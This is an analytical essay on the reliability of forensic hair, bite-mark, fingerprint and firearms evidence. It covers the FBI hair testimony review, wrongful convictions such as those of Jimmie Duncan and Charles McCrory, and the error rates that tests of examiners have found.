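Brandon Garrett's *Bad Hair* (2016) describes the case of Santae Tribble, a teenager tried for murder in Washington, D.C., in 1980. A police informant said Tribble had admitted involvement, while several witnesses placed him at his mother's home in Maryland. Prosecutors also relied on an FBI analyst who had examined hairs from a stocking mask that the killer dropped near the scene. Tribble spent two decades in prison. A judge declared him innocent in 2012, after a DNA test contradicted the hair evidence.

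DNA testing can check either the hair comparison or the verdict. If a laboratory tests the same hair that the examiner compared, it can learn whether the hair came from the defendant. In a 2002 recheck summarized by the US standards agency NIST, DNA testing excluded 9 of 80 associations that examiners had made under the microscope. If the laboratory tests semen from a rape and the profile belongs to another man, the verdict is probably wrong, but the test does not directly show where the hair came from.

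Even a DNA test showing that a hair came from someone else does not prove that the examiner misread it, since two people's hairs can look alike. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, a study for the National Registry of Exonerations. They could not tell an examiner's mistake from the method's poor power to distinguish people without re-examining the hairs.

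### The FBI review

DNA cleared Tribble and two other men, Donald Gates and Kirk Odom, between 2009 and 2012. A different FBI hair examiner had testified against each of them. Michael Malone, the examiner at Gates's 1982 trial, called Gates's hairs "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on the victim's body. In July 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old hair cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

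Norman Reimer, NACDL's executive director, described how the review worked in The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* (2015). The four organizations first agreed on what an examiner could properly say about a hair. The FBI and the two defense organizations then reviewed cases independently, and had a procedure for settling disagreements. Because the two sides had opposing interests in how many errors the review found, its results are harder to dismiss than those of an audit by either side alone.

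By March 2015 the FBI had counted about 21,700 cases in which its laboratory had compared hairs. Reviewers kept those in which the comparison linked the defendant to the crime, a conviction followed, the laboratory had done no DNA analysis, and the work dated from before 2000. That left nearly 3,000 cases, of which the FBI had reviewed about 500. In 268 of these, an examiner had testified against the defendant at trial. Reviewers needed a transcript, which is often hard to find for trials 15 to 30 years old, so these cases were not a random sample.

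After a trial run on 12 transcripts, the FBI wrote guidance for coding the rest. Reviewers looked for three types of error:

- Type 1: the examiner stated or implied that a hair came from one particular person and nobody else. Hairs are not distinctive enough under a microscope to support this.
- Type 2: the examiner gave a probability, or an opinion about how rare the match was, that could lead jurors to think valid statistics existed. None did, because nobody knows how many people have hairs that look the same.
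- Type 3: the examiner cited the number of hairs or cases he had worked on to strengthen the conclusion. As Wisconsin Watch (2017) explained, analysts cannot remember every hair they have seen, and comparing even billions would leave the number of lookalikes unknown.

An examiner who stayed within the agreed limits would say only that the hair could have come from the defendant, and that the number of other possible sources was unknown.

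The FBI review counted a transcript as erroneous if it contained a single erroneous statement, even if the witness cautioned elsewhere that, for example, hair comparison is not an exact science. Virginia's review of state hair testimony was more lenient. Guidance from the Virginia Department of Forensic Science let reviewers consider the surrounding explanation if no reasonable person would have misunderstood the witness, though they had to flag doubtful cases. The FBI's rule probably caught some trivial errors. In one case, reviewers counted a remark about a hair that had become tangled with a thread in storage. But erroneous transcripts averaged four or five errors each, according to later figures, so the overall result does not depend on isolated slips.

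The four organizations announced the first results in NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015). Examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials. Of 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or written reports. Reimer's article gives the total as 27. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. By then states had executed nine of the condemned defendants, and five more had died of other causes on death row.

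The figures of 90, 95 and 96 percent quoted for these results all come from the same count, 257 of 268, or 95.9 percent. The announcement's headline used "at least 90%", which would remain true if the share fell a little as the review continued. The phrase "more than 95%" comes from a Washington Post report, and the Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015) repeated it.

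The reviewers judged what examiners told the jury about a match, not whether the match was right, so none of these percentages measures how often examiners picked the wrong person. Even if all 268 defendants had left the hairs, an examiner who told each jury that the odds against a coincidence were 10,000 to 1 would have made a Type 2 error every time, because he had no data to support the number. Cole and colleagues point out that a 96 percent rate of erroneous testimony is compatible with any false positive rate from 0 to 100 percent. Most of the 257 defendants have not been exonerated, and many may be guilty.

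The review establishes that jurors in nearly every trial it covered heard claims that the FBI now says its science could not support.

### What examiners wrote and what they told juries

The FBI has never announced that the review is complete. The latest figures come from a 2018 study of its causes that the FBI commissioned from a consultancy, ABS Group. Cole and colleagues compiled them:

| Figures released | Documents reviewed | Documents with errors | Share |
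|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 268 trial transcripts | 257 | 96% |
| 2018 | 484 trial transcripts | 450 | 93% |
| 2018 | 1,729 laboratory reports | 856 | 50% |

Examiners made erroneous statements nearly twice as often in court as in their written reports. Some of the gap may arise because testimony is longer than a report and the reports followed templates. The cases may also differ. Reviewers used a report when they had no transcript, and many of those cases probably ended in guilty pleas. Close cases tend to go to trial, and they give an expert more reason to overstate the evidence. Cole and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that examiners wanted to help win the trial, perhaps under pressure from prosecutors.

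The Emerson Stevens case, in which both the written report and the trial testimony survive, fits that explanation. Myron Scholberg, a former FBI examiner, wrote in his report that a hair was microscopically like the victim's and "could have originated from her". At trial he repeated this but went further, saying that the hair had "a unique pattern". According to the prosecutor's closing argument, he also told the jury that two people were unlikely to have hair that he, with his great experience, could not tell apart.

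Specialists had known about the problem for years. At a symposium the FBI hosted in 1985, its senior staff accepted that nobody could identify one person from a hair. The forensic scientist Peter DeForest complained there about experts who wrote that two hairs could share an origin and then testified that, in thousands of examinations, they had never seen two people's hairs match. He called such testimony "very misleading". The FBI adopted no formal guidance after the meeting. Two former heads of its hair unit later said they had not been properly trained to say how often different people's hairs might appear to match. The 2018 study mainly blamed weak leadership and overconfident laboratory managers.

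Jurors had no access to this discussion among experts. A defense lawyer who had read the symposium's proceedings could have asked the examiner about it, but the examiner had little reason to bring it up.

Outsiders still cannot check the review. The FBI has not published the transcripts, the case names or its coding rules. It also has not said how many errors of each type reviewers found, though Type 2 was the most common. Researchers had to reconstruct the method through freedom-of-information requests and interviews. The scholar David Kaye has argued that nobody can independently evaluate the error figures without the documents. Opposing parties worked on the review together, which makes the main finding credible, but people who quote the 96 percent figure are trusting experts whose work they cannot inspect.

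### Hair testimony outside the FBI

The FBI had trained several hundred state and local hair examiners in two-week courses, so many people expected the same problem across the country. Up to 17 states have begun their own reviews, but none has published results. Cole and colleagues therefore applied the FBI's categories to exonerations. They found 125 people, exonerated since 1989, whose convictions rested at least partly on microscopic hair comparison. The exonerees served an average of more than 15 years, and 15 had been sentenced to death.

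State and local examiners had linked the defendant to a hair in 99 of the exoneration cases, and had testified erroneously in 39 percent of those, far below the FBI's rate. An audit by the Texas Forensic Science Commission found errors in 25 of 58 trials with Texas examiners, or 43 percent. The true rate in the exoneration cases may be higher, since the researchers lacked complete transcripts for about 70 percent of them and often worked from excerpts in court filings or news stories. But the Texas reviewers did have transcripts, and the error rate they found was still less than half the FBI's.

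Garrett and Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, had earlier read the trial transcripts of people later cleared by DNA. Their 2009 article, *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, covered several forensic methods. According to Cole and colleagues, it revealed egregious hair testimony in many trials, but at a far lower rate than the FBI review did. These studies suggest that FBI examiners overstated hair evidence more often than other examiners did.

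In a 2023 study of forensic errors in wrongful convictions for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, John Morgan writes that right after the 1985 symposium, many analysts told juries only that hairs had similar physical characteristics. Almost all of them gradually moved to the strongest wording suggested at the symposium, that a hair was "consistent with" the defendant's. Morgan calls this shift "probative value creep".

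The FBI review classed "consistent with" as appropriate language. In the exoneration cases, 61 percent of state and local examiners had used only appropriate language, and juries still convicted innocent people. At Steven Avery's 1985 trial in Wisconsin for a rape he did not commit, the analyst said a hair from his shirt was "similar" to and "consistent" with the victim's. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that she could not give a probability. In the Central Park jogger case in New York, an examiner testified properly that hairs on a defendant "could have" come from the victim, but the prosecutor told the jury in closing that they "matched".

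Cole and colleagues conclude that appropriate testimony was just as damaging as erroneous testimony. Their numbers do not quite prove this, because if most examiners everywhere used cautious language, it would turn up in most wrongful convictions even if it did no harm. The Texas audit offers a rough comparison, since its reviewers did not select cases for innocence. Examiners there had testified appropriately in 57 percent of trials, compared with 61 percent among exonerations, so wrongful convictions do not seem to have been concentrated in trials with overstated testimony. The samples are small, and both leave out trials that ended in acquittal, where careful wording may have made a difference. But they give little reason to think that better wording alone would have protected defendants, because jurors who hear that a hair is "consistent with" the defendant's must still guess how many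 other people could have left it.

### Jimmie Duncan and the work of Michael West

Nobody has reviewed bite-mark testimony on the scale of the FBI's hair review, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. In December 1993 Jimmie Duncan, of West Monroe, Louisiana, was looking after his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, Haley Oliveaux. He said he had left her in the bath while he washed dishes and came back to find her unresponsive. According to KATC, a Louisiana television station, the pathologist Steven Hayne thought he saw bite marks during the autopsy and called in a dentist, Michael West.

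Webster (2025), in *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis*, reported that a video of the examination shows West, a dentist, repeatedly grinding a mold of Duncan's teeth into the dead child's face and arm. In 1998, prosecutors told the jury that the marks came from Duncan. West did not testify, because the American Board of Forensic Odontology had suspended him for misidentifying tooth marks, but prosecutors used his analysis, and the jury sentenced Duncan to death. At a hearing in 2024, Duncan's lawyer argued that the marks were a fraud.

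The prosecution also had a jailhouse informant. Prosecutors did not disclose a letter in which he appeared to offer his help in exchange for leniency, and he later admitted that Duncan "never said he was guilty".

A Louisiana judge, Alvin Sharp, threw out the conviction in April 2025, finding that the bite-mark analysis was "not scientifically defensible". New medical testimony suggested that Haley had drowned by accident and that earlier head injuries could have explained some of the findings. Duncan left prison on bail that December. On June 29, 2026, the Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld Sharp's decision. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Justice Cade Cole wrote that the new evidence undermined the forensic and medical basis of the murder charge, rather than just offering "a competing interpretation of the trial evidence". The court held it much more probable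 than not that no rational juror would now convict Duncan. It was applying the state's factual innocence law for the first time (Reutter, 2026, *Louisiana Supreme Court Announces Framework Governing Factual Innocence Claims*).

The district attorney, Steve Tew, still believes Duncan is guilty. He argued that the state does not need bite marks to put Duncan "in the apartment alone with this child", but nobody disputed who was in the apartment. The jury had to decide whether Haley's death was a murder, and a bite would have made it look like an attack. Tew has until June 2027 to decide whether to retry Duncan (Webster and Flynn, 2026, *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man*).

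Another case shows how little a jury could do to check West's claims. After Georgia Kemp, 84, was murdered in Mississippi in 1992, the autopsy found no bite marks on her body. Three days later, the doctor who had performed it asked for further study. Criminal Legal News' *Mississippi Supreme Court Vacates Capital Murder Conviction* describes how West examined the exhumed body under ultraviolet light and reported marks that were otherwise invisible. His testimony helped send Eddie Lee Howard to death row. The argument from *Marx*, that laymen can look for themselves, fails when the reported marks can't be seen with the unaided eye.

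*Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner* (Webster, 2026) counts Duncan as the tenth prisoner freed after a conviction that relied partly on evidence from West and Hayne. West has since said that he no longer considers bite-mark analysis reliable enough for court. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that one suspended dentist tells us little about his colleagues. But without measured error rates or written rules for declaring a match, judges had only his reputation to help them tell his work from theirs.

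### Charles McCrory

Richard Souviron, the dentist in Charles McCrory's case, had a much better reputation, and his testimony had helped to convict Ted Bundy. McCrory's wife, Julie Bonds, was found beaten and stabbed in her home in Andalusia, Alabama, on May 31, 1985. According to CBS News, detectives focused on two small marks on her upper right arm. Souviron told the jury that McCrory's teeth had made them. McCrory's trial lawyer, Larry Grissett, recalls that his own dentist sat through the testimony and told him there was "no way" Souviron could say that. The jury convicted McCrory, and he received a life sentence.

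Souviron later withdrew his conclusion. In her statement on *McCrory v. Alabama*, U.S. Supreme Court Justice Sotomayor (2024) quotes an affidavit in which he wrote that he would "fully recant" his testimony. In 2021, two other forensic dentists, who had both once believed in bite-mark evidence, testified without pay that the injury was not a human bite. In reply, the prosecution offered only the transcript of the original trial.

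The Alabama court still refused a new trial. It reasoned that Souviron had followed the standards of his time, so the new testimony only attacked the credibility of a witness from the original trial. It also thought the jury would probably have convicted without him. The Intercept (2024) reported a prosecutor's argument that jurors could have compared the marks with the mold of McCrory's teeth themselves, and the judge agreed. This reasoning goes further than *Marx*, where dentists had explained the exhibits. Sotomayor doubted that the mold could have reached the jury without an expert.

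She agreed with her colleagues' decision not to hear the case in July 2024, because federal courts had not yet worked through claims like his. But she said the usual route for reopening a conviction is poorly suited to discredited science. Alabama requires newly discovered facts that the prisoner could not have found earlier. That rule suits evidence such as a murder weapon, which turns up on a particular day, but scientific opinion shifts over years. McCrory first went to court in 2002, seven years before the National Research Council's report. He cited a magazine article in which Souviron said that nobody could make a positive identification from a bite mark, and he lost. But a prisoner who waits for scientists to agree may be told that he should have filed sooner.

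Federal judge R. Austin Huffaker Jr. vacated McCrory's conviction on September 21, 2026. He called the case against McCrory "thin" and bite-mark analysis "grossly unreliable", and gave Alabama six months to retry him or release him. Segura and Smith (2026), in *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder*, reported on October 28 that the state had asked Huffaker to reconsider and McCrory was still in prison while his lawyers sought his release on bond.

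His case differs from DNA exonerations because no test has identified another killer, so the argument against his conviction depends on whether the original evidence was worth anything. The expert who gave that evidence now says it was not. The Alabama courts found this recantation insufficient, although the expert's original testimony had persuaded the jury.

### What a list of exonerations can show

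The Innocence Project, which represents both Duncan and McCrory, counts at least 42 wrongful convictions and indictments involving bite marks in Innocence Project's *What to Know About Charles McCrory*. The cases differ a good deal in how firmly they establish innocence:

- DNA testing cleared Keith Harward in 2016, after he had spent 33 years in prison in Virginia for a murder and rape. Dentists had testified that his teeth matched bites on the surviving victim.
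- Steven Mark Chaney won his case in Texas under a 2013 law that lets prisoners challenge a conviction when the science behind it changes. The court called the bite mark the "linchpin" of the prosecution's case and the rest of its evidence weak.
- Robert Lyons was arrested in 1989 for the murder of Lori Stabenow in Eugene, Oregon. A court vacated his conviction in June 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science*, reported his release.
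- Sheila Denton spent 15 years in prison for a 2004 murder in Georgia. A judge reversed her conviction in 2020, and prosecutors dropped the charges in September 2026, according to the Innocence Project's *After 21 Years, Sheila Denton Is Exonerated in 2004 Murder*.

The Innocence Project includes Duncan among its 42, but the Death Penalty Information Center leaves him off its list of exonerations because prosecutors may retry him. Denton was convicted in 2006, although some forensic dentists say the errors date from the 1980s and 1990s.

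Forty-two known failures cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many defendants have faced bite-mark evidence. They would be 42 percent of the cases if there had been 100 such defendants, but less than half of one percent if there had been 10,000. There are surely other failures that have not been found. To be exonerated, a prisoner usually needs surviving evidence, a lawyer willing to work for years, and a court willing to hear the case. DNA is also most useful in rapes and murders, where the attacker is likely to have left some. Error rates for hair comparison are hard to calculate for the same reason. In 2015 the Innocence Project counted faulty hair evidence in 74 of 329 DNA exonerations, or 22 percent, but that figure doesn't show how often hair comparisons are wrong.

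We also cannot say how many of these people would have gone free without the expert's testimony. *Forensic Science Evidence* cites a 2018 analysis in which 98 percent of 133 DNA exonerations involved more than one source of error, such as a mistaken eyewitness or official misconduct. Tribble's jury heard an informant as well as the FBI analyst. The jurors may have deferred to the analyst, or they may have believed the informant and treated the hair evidence as confirmation.

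## Tests of examiners: how often the methods give wrong answers

Tests with known answers can show how often examiners are wrong, which a list of exonerations cannot. Researchers have run only small tests of this kind for bite marks and hair, mostly after courts had begun admitting the evidence. They have tested fingerprint and firearms examiners more thoroughly.

### Teeth and skin

*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a draft review for NIST, considered more than 400 publications and concluded that the data support none of the method's three premises: that each person's front teeth are unique, that skin records their pattern accurately, and that dentists can interpret the pattern.

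Support for the first premise came largely from a 1984 calculation by Rawson and colleagues, who measured 12 features in each of 397 bites in wax and put the chance of two bites agreeing on all 12 at less than one in six trillion. PCAST points out that they assumed without evidence that the features were independent, and that they never checked whether any of the bites matched each other.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the features are independent. Suppose each of 12 features can take 12 equally common values. If the features are independent, the chance that two people match on all of them is one in 12¹², or about one in nine trillion. If the features come in pairs, and one feature in each pair determines the other, only six vary independently and the chance rises to one in 12⁶, or about one in three million. The California Supreme Court had rejected this kind of unsupported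 multiplication in *Collins*, 16 years before the dentists published theirs.

Mary Bush, who later testified in the *Dean* hearing, and two colleagues checked the calculation by laser-scanning 344 dental casts. Under the 1984 model, the chance of finding a five-tooth match in the collection was less than one in a million, but they found 32. Rawson and colleagues had written that five matching teeth were enough to be confident that nobody else's teeth could produce the same match. The 344 casts make about 59,000 pairs, so roughly one pair in 1,800 matched. At that rate, a city with a million adults would have more than 500 who matched any given suspect on five teeth.

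Other evidence for uniqueness was thin. In 1982 Reidar Sognnaes, one of the dentists who testified against Walter Marx, published a widely cited comparison of identical twins. According to Sauerwein and colleagues, he and his co-authors studied five pairs and gave no measure of similarity or error. Earlier, in 1960, the British dentist Ron Fearnhead matched dental models to bites in cheese, apples and chocolate. He got the matches right, but then found an unrelated model that fitted the marks "just as perfectly". He concluded that courts should never admit identifications from tooth marks bruised into flesh.

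Skin makes the problem worse because it stretches. Lewis and Marroquin (2015) pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers, who held their arms in one of four positions. Individual tooth widths in the marks were distorted by up to 53.8 percent, and the width of the arch by up to 41.9 percent. The distortion varied along the arch, so a dentist could not correct it by enlarging or shrinking a photograph.

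In experiments on cadavers, Bush and colleagues found that no two bites from the same set of teeth looked alike. Dead skin differs from living skin because it loses elasticity and does not swell or heal. Sauerwein and colleagues think the cadaver studies probably make the method look better than it is, because a real victim moves during the bite and the wound changes afterward. Nobody has tested this directly, and an ethics board might well refuse to let researchers bite volunteers hard enough to do so.

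### Whether dentists agree that a wound is a bite

In Jimmie Duncan's case, the decision that a wound was a bite helped turn a possible drowning into a murder case. To test how dentists make that decision, Freeman and Pretty showed photographs of 100 injuries to dentists certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology. They asked whether each photograph gave enough evidence for an opinion, whether the injury was a human bite, and whether the dentist could see distinct arches and tooth marks.

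PCAST reports that 38 dentists completed the test, while Sauerwein and colleagues report 39. All the dentists agreed on the first question in only 4 of the 100 cases, and at least 90 percent of them agreed on all three questions in only 8 cases.

The test measured only how often the dentists agreed, because nobody checked their answers against the true cause of each injury. But when a group splits evenly over whether a wound is a bite, about half of its members must be wrong. A juror who hears only one dentist has no way of knowing that another might have said the opposite.

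Experience did not seem to help. In an Australian study by Page and colleagues (2013), 15 forensic dentists examined six images, five of them showing wounds that living victims had confirmed as bites. Dentists with more than 20 years of experience tended to disagree most about whether a mark came from human teeth. One said he knew "from experience" that an image showed teeth, while another had "never seen anything like that" and doubted that the same image showed a bite. British dentists whom Reesu and Brown tested in 2016 also disagreed with one another, and some changed their answers when they saw the same marks eight weeks later.

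### Naming the biter

In 1975, the year of the *Marx* decision, Whittaker published a test of whether examiners could match bites to the people who made them. Twenty-four volunteers bit skin from freshly slaughtered pigs, and two examiners tried to match photographs of the marks with models of the volunteers' teeth. They got 28 percent wrong with photographs taken immediately after the bite, 65 percent wrong with those taken an hour later, and 84 percent wrong with those taken a day later. Someone guessing among 24 models would be wrong about 96 percent of the time, so the marks carried some information, but most of it was gone within a day.

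Later tests involved more examiners. PCAST describes three that measured how often certified dentists matched a bite to the wrong person:

- Arheart and Pretty (2001) gave 32 dentists four bite marks and seven dental models. The dentists rated 11 percent of comparisons with the wrong model as at least a possible match.
- In another test from 2001, ten dentists each judged ten bites in pig skin, with two possible biters for each. The average false positive rate was 15.9 percent.
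- Avon and colleagues (2010) used a machine to make bites in live pigs with the teeth of three people, but gave examiners models from only two of them, plus a model from someone who had made no bites. When the true biter was missing, the certified dentists still named somebody in 17 percent of cases.

In the last two tests, about one in six comparisons with the wrong set of teeth ended in a false match. All three tests were small, and pig skin differs from human skin. In the first, the answer key was doubtful, because three of the four bites came from criminal cases and the researchers presumed that the convicted defendants had made them. Still, all three tests had poor results, and no dentist has produced a well-designed test with much better ones. When PCAST (2017) asked practitioners and agencies for research it had overlooked, nobody identified a study that established the method's accuracy.

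Dentists also struggled with the easier question of whether an adult or a child had made a bite mark. Whittaker and colleagues (1998) showed 50 marks from court cases to 29 forensic dental experts and 80 other people, including students and laypeople. Given one mark from an adult and one from a child, the groups would have correctly told which was which 62 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Here too the researchers had to assume the court verdicts were correct.

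### Why closed-set tests flatter examiners

The first two of those matching tests probably overstated the dentists' accuracy because they were closed-set tests, in which the true source is always among the options. An examiner can get every answer right in such a test by choosing the closest option. In an open-set test, the true source may be absent, so the closest option may be wrong. A case with an innocent suspect is like an open-set test. If his teeth resemble the wound more than those of the other people the dentist has seen, a dentist who chooses the closest option will wrongly identify him as the biter.

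Firearms research shows how large the effect can be. Firearms examiners compare marks on fired bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from a particular gun. PCAST compared studies with different designs:

| Design | Correct answers | Inconclusive | False positives | False positive rate, inconclusives dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set (four studies) | 10,205 | 23 | 2 | 0.02% |
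| Partly open set (Miami-Dade) | 188 | 138 | 4 | 2.1% |
| Open set (Ames Laboratory) | 1,421 | 735 | 22 | 1.5% |

When the right gun could be missing, examiners made false matches at a rate 75 to 100 times higher than in closed sets, where it was always present, and they answered "inconclusive" far more often. Examiners could work out that a set was closed without being told. In one closed-set study, the researchers acknowledged that participants could have guessed it from the answer sheet. An examiner who finds a good match for the first few cartridge cases will also come to expect one for the rest.

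The studies used different guns, so the design may not explain the whole gap. But the guns in the closed-set studies were, if anything, harder to tell apart, because the factory had made them one after another. The Ames study used 25 new pistols that were not made consecutively.

A group that helps set standards for firearms examination replied that tests with sets of samples reflect real work, because examiners often begin by sorting all the ammunition from a crime scene. PCAST answered that examiners tell juries that a bullet came from the defendant's gun, not how they sorted the ammunition, so a test should measure that claim. Stephen Bunch, who had helped run an early firearms study at the FBI, accepted that sets give examiners hints but thought some of these studies could still be informative. From his own test of eight examiners, he estimated that the false positive rate was probably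 no higher than 4.3 percent.

Routine proficiency tests have a similar weakness. Laboratories use them to check their staff, usually with only one or two problems a year. The president of the main company that sells them told PCAST that the forensic community prefers easy tests, and that testing companies worry about losing business if theirs seem too hard. The company's fingerprint tests only occasionally include a print that matches none of the options. It also grades answers by whether they agree with most participants, so if most examiners make the same mistake, the mistake counts as correct. An expert who truthfully tells a jury that he has passed every test may never have been tested on a problem where the right answer was "no match", as it would be if the suspect were innocent.

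### Hair comparison

Practitioners who defended hair comparison in court said tests supported it. Their best-known evidence was a 1974 study by Gaudette, in which one examiner compared 861 head hairs from 100 people. The examiner could not tell the two hairs apart in nine of about 370,000 pairs, which suggests a false positive rate of about 1 in 40,000.

But the examiner knew the hairs came from different people, so he had a reason to keep searching until he found a difference. Someone who called every pair different would have scored even better. Wickenheiser and Hepworth (1990) used a similar design with two examiners and also looked at hairs from the same head. According to PCAST, both examiners recognized only 2 of 15 pairs that should have matched.

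Gaudette's later work gave a less favorable result. In 1978 he gave each of three trainees a hair and asked them to find any matches among hairs from 100 people. They declared six matches, and three were wrong, all made by the same trainee. When two experienced examiners reviewed two of his three wrong choices, each ruled out a different one.

That small test gives two different error rates. The trainees made three false matches in about 300 comparisons, a false positive rate of 1 percent, but half of the matches they declared were wrong. Each trainee had 99 chances to make a false match and one chance to make a true one, so even a low false positive rate produced as many false matches as true ones.

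The same distinction matters for the 2002 DNA recheck, the best evidence from real cases. Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, reviewed 170 hairs that the FBI had received between 1996 and 2000. The laboratory had tested mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and which survives in hair shafts. Examiners had compared 136 of the hairs under a microscope:

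| Microscope result | DNA consistent with the same person | DNA showed different people | No clear DNA result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 69 | 9 | 2 |
| Inconclusive | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 17 | 2 |

The 9 errors in 80 associations, or 11 percent, are the share of declared matches that were wrong. To get a false positive rate, one has to start instead with the hairs that came from different people and count how many the examiners matched. DNA identified 46 such hairs (9 + 20 + 17), and examiners had associated 9 of them with the wrong person:

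9 / 46 = 20 percent

If we drop the inconclusive answers and count only hairs on which examiners reached a conclusion, the rate is higher:

9 / (9 + 17) = 35 percent

The 11 percent figure is lower because most of the hairs came from the person in question. Of the 130 hairs with clear DNA results, 84 were consistent with that person. If only one hair in ten had come from that person, examiners working at the same rates would have been wrong in about two thirds of their associations.

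These rates are rough. The 35 percent figure is based on only 26 hairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 54 percent. The hairs also came from casework, not from a controlled sample. Relatives on the mother's side share mitochondrial DNA, and some unrelated people do too, so a few of the 69 apparent successes may also be errors. The results for exclusions are more encouraging, because DNA never contradicted examiners when they said that a hair did not come from someone.

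In *Forensic Hair Comparisons*, a presentation for the National Academies, Houck argued that the nine cases were not necessarily mistakes. If a bloodstain and a suspect are both type A positive and DNA later rules the suspect out, the blood typing was still correct. This is a fair defense of the examiners' observations, but there are no statistics on how common a hair's appearance is, as there are for blood types. A group of hair specialists acknowledged in its response to PCAST that the method's error rate "is not currently known".

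PCAST accepts that 9 in 80 is not a false positive rate, but considers it more important than one because it shows how often FBI associations were wrong in practice. The figure is useful for cases like those in the sample, but it would greatly overstate the reliability of an association in a case where police had little other reason to suspect the defendant.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners once made bolder claims than forensic dentists. A 1984 Justice Department manual called fingerprinting "infallible", and a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases. Nobody ran a large test of either claim until after the National Research Council's 2009 report.

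FBI scientists and their collaborators then ran a black-box study (Ulery and colleagues, 2011) in which they gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. To make the test realistic, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes to use in the pairs that did not match. PCAST reports 6 false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or 1 in 604. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. Examiners correctly matched 92.5 percent of pairs from the same finger.

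A second study, by the Miami-Dade police, produced 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24. The researchers thought 35 of these were probably clerical errors, such as writing down the wrong finger. Without them the rate falls to 1 in 137. PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results, and the researchers could not be certain which were clerical. A clerical error in casework can also send the wrong person to prison if no colleague catches it.

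Hicklin and colleagues repeated the test with 156 examiners and prints from a newer FBI database (*Accuracy and reproducibility of latent print decisions*, 2025). Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2 percent of their responses to prints from different people, and one examiner made most of those errors. This is close to the first FBI result, although the database had grown and could supply more similar prints from different people.

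The difference between a rate of 1 in 6 and a rate of 1 in 604 can decide a case. Suppose one of ten people must have bitten a victim, all ten are equally likely beforehand, and police pick one at random for a dentist to examine. Assume that the dentist recognizes the true biter 80 percent of the time and wrongly matches an innocent person 17 percent of the time. In 1,000 such cases:

- Police pick the real biter 100 times, and the dentist declares 80 correct matches.
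- Police pick an innocent person 900 times, and the dentist declares 153 false matches.

Only 80 of the 233 matches, about 34 percent, are to the right person. The Bayes factor formula gives the same answer: 0.80 / 0.17 = 4.7, and 4.7 / (4.7 + 9) = 0.34. The match raises the probability of guilt from 10 percent to 34 percent, so it has some value as evidence, but the suspect is still more likely innocent than guilty.

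With a false positive rate of 1 in 604, the 900 innocent people would produce one or two false matches, and about 98 percent of all matches would be right. At the Miami-Dade fingerprint rate of 1 in 24, about 68 percent of matches would be right.

The 17 percent rate may be somewhat too high for this example, because the dentists in the pig experiment had three wrong people to choose from. A lone innocent suspect might face only a third of that risk. The probability that a match is correct would then be about 61 percent, and roughly two matches in five would still implicate an innocent person.

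### Firearms and the dispute over inconclusive answers

The open-set study in the table above is the firearms study by the Ames Laboratory, a national laboratory with no ties to law enforcement. Each of 218 examiners received 15 problems and had to decide in each whether a cartridge case came from the same pistol as three test-fired ones. The examiners did not know that the right answer was yes in five problems and no in ten.

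Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. Together they did 50 different-source comparisons, so they were wrong on 40 percent of them. The other 213 examiners made two false matches in more than 2,100 such comparisons. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to a particular witness's accuracy, and a court would need to see that witness's own test results.

The average itself depends on what one does with the 735 inconclusive answers. The examiners made 2,178 comparisons between different guns, and the same data give three error rates:

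- With inconclusive answers dropped: 22 / (1,421 + 22) = 1.5 percent, or 1 in 66.
- With inconclusive answers counted as correct: 22 / 2,178 = 1.0 percent, or 1 in 99.
- With inconclusive answers counted as errors: (22 + 735) / 2,178 = 35 percent, or about 1 in 3.

PCAST dropped inconclusive answers from the total because a defendant usually faces a definite conclusion in court, so jurors need to know how often definite conclusions are wrong. Many firearms examiners prefer to keep inconclusives in the total as acceptable answers. Some cartridge cases carry too little detail to support a conclusion, and an examiner who admits this is acting as a careful scientist should. Some laboratories also require very strong evidence to rule a gun out. Arkes and Koehler (2022), in *Inconclusives and error rates in forensic science*, argued that an inconclusive answer is neither right nor wrong, since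 it makes no claim about the source.

Critics reply that every pair in a test has a right answer, and that examiners can protect their scores by calling the hard ones inconclusive. In an FBI study from 2005, examiners called 97 percent of 704 different-source comparisons inconclusive and made no false matches. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would also make no false matches. Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argued that an inconclusive answer is an error when the sample contains enough information for a conclusion.

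Both sides have a point, but they are measuring different things. The 35 percent figure is how often examiners failed to exclude a gun that had not fired the cartridge. That matters to a defendant who needs the evidence to exonerate him, but it is not how often examiners wrongly declare a match. For a juror who has heard an examiner declare a match, the relevant rate is between 1.0 and 1.5 percent, provided that examiners are as cautious at work as they were in the test. If in real cases they would have declared a match for even 5 percent of the pairs they called inconclusive, that would add 37 false matches and raise the rate to 2.7 percent of all comparisons. Nobody can rule this out, because the participants knew they were taking a test.

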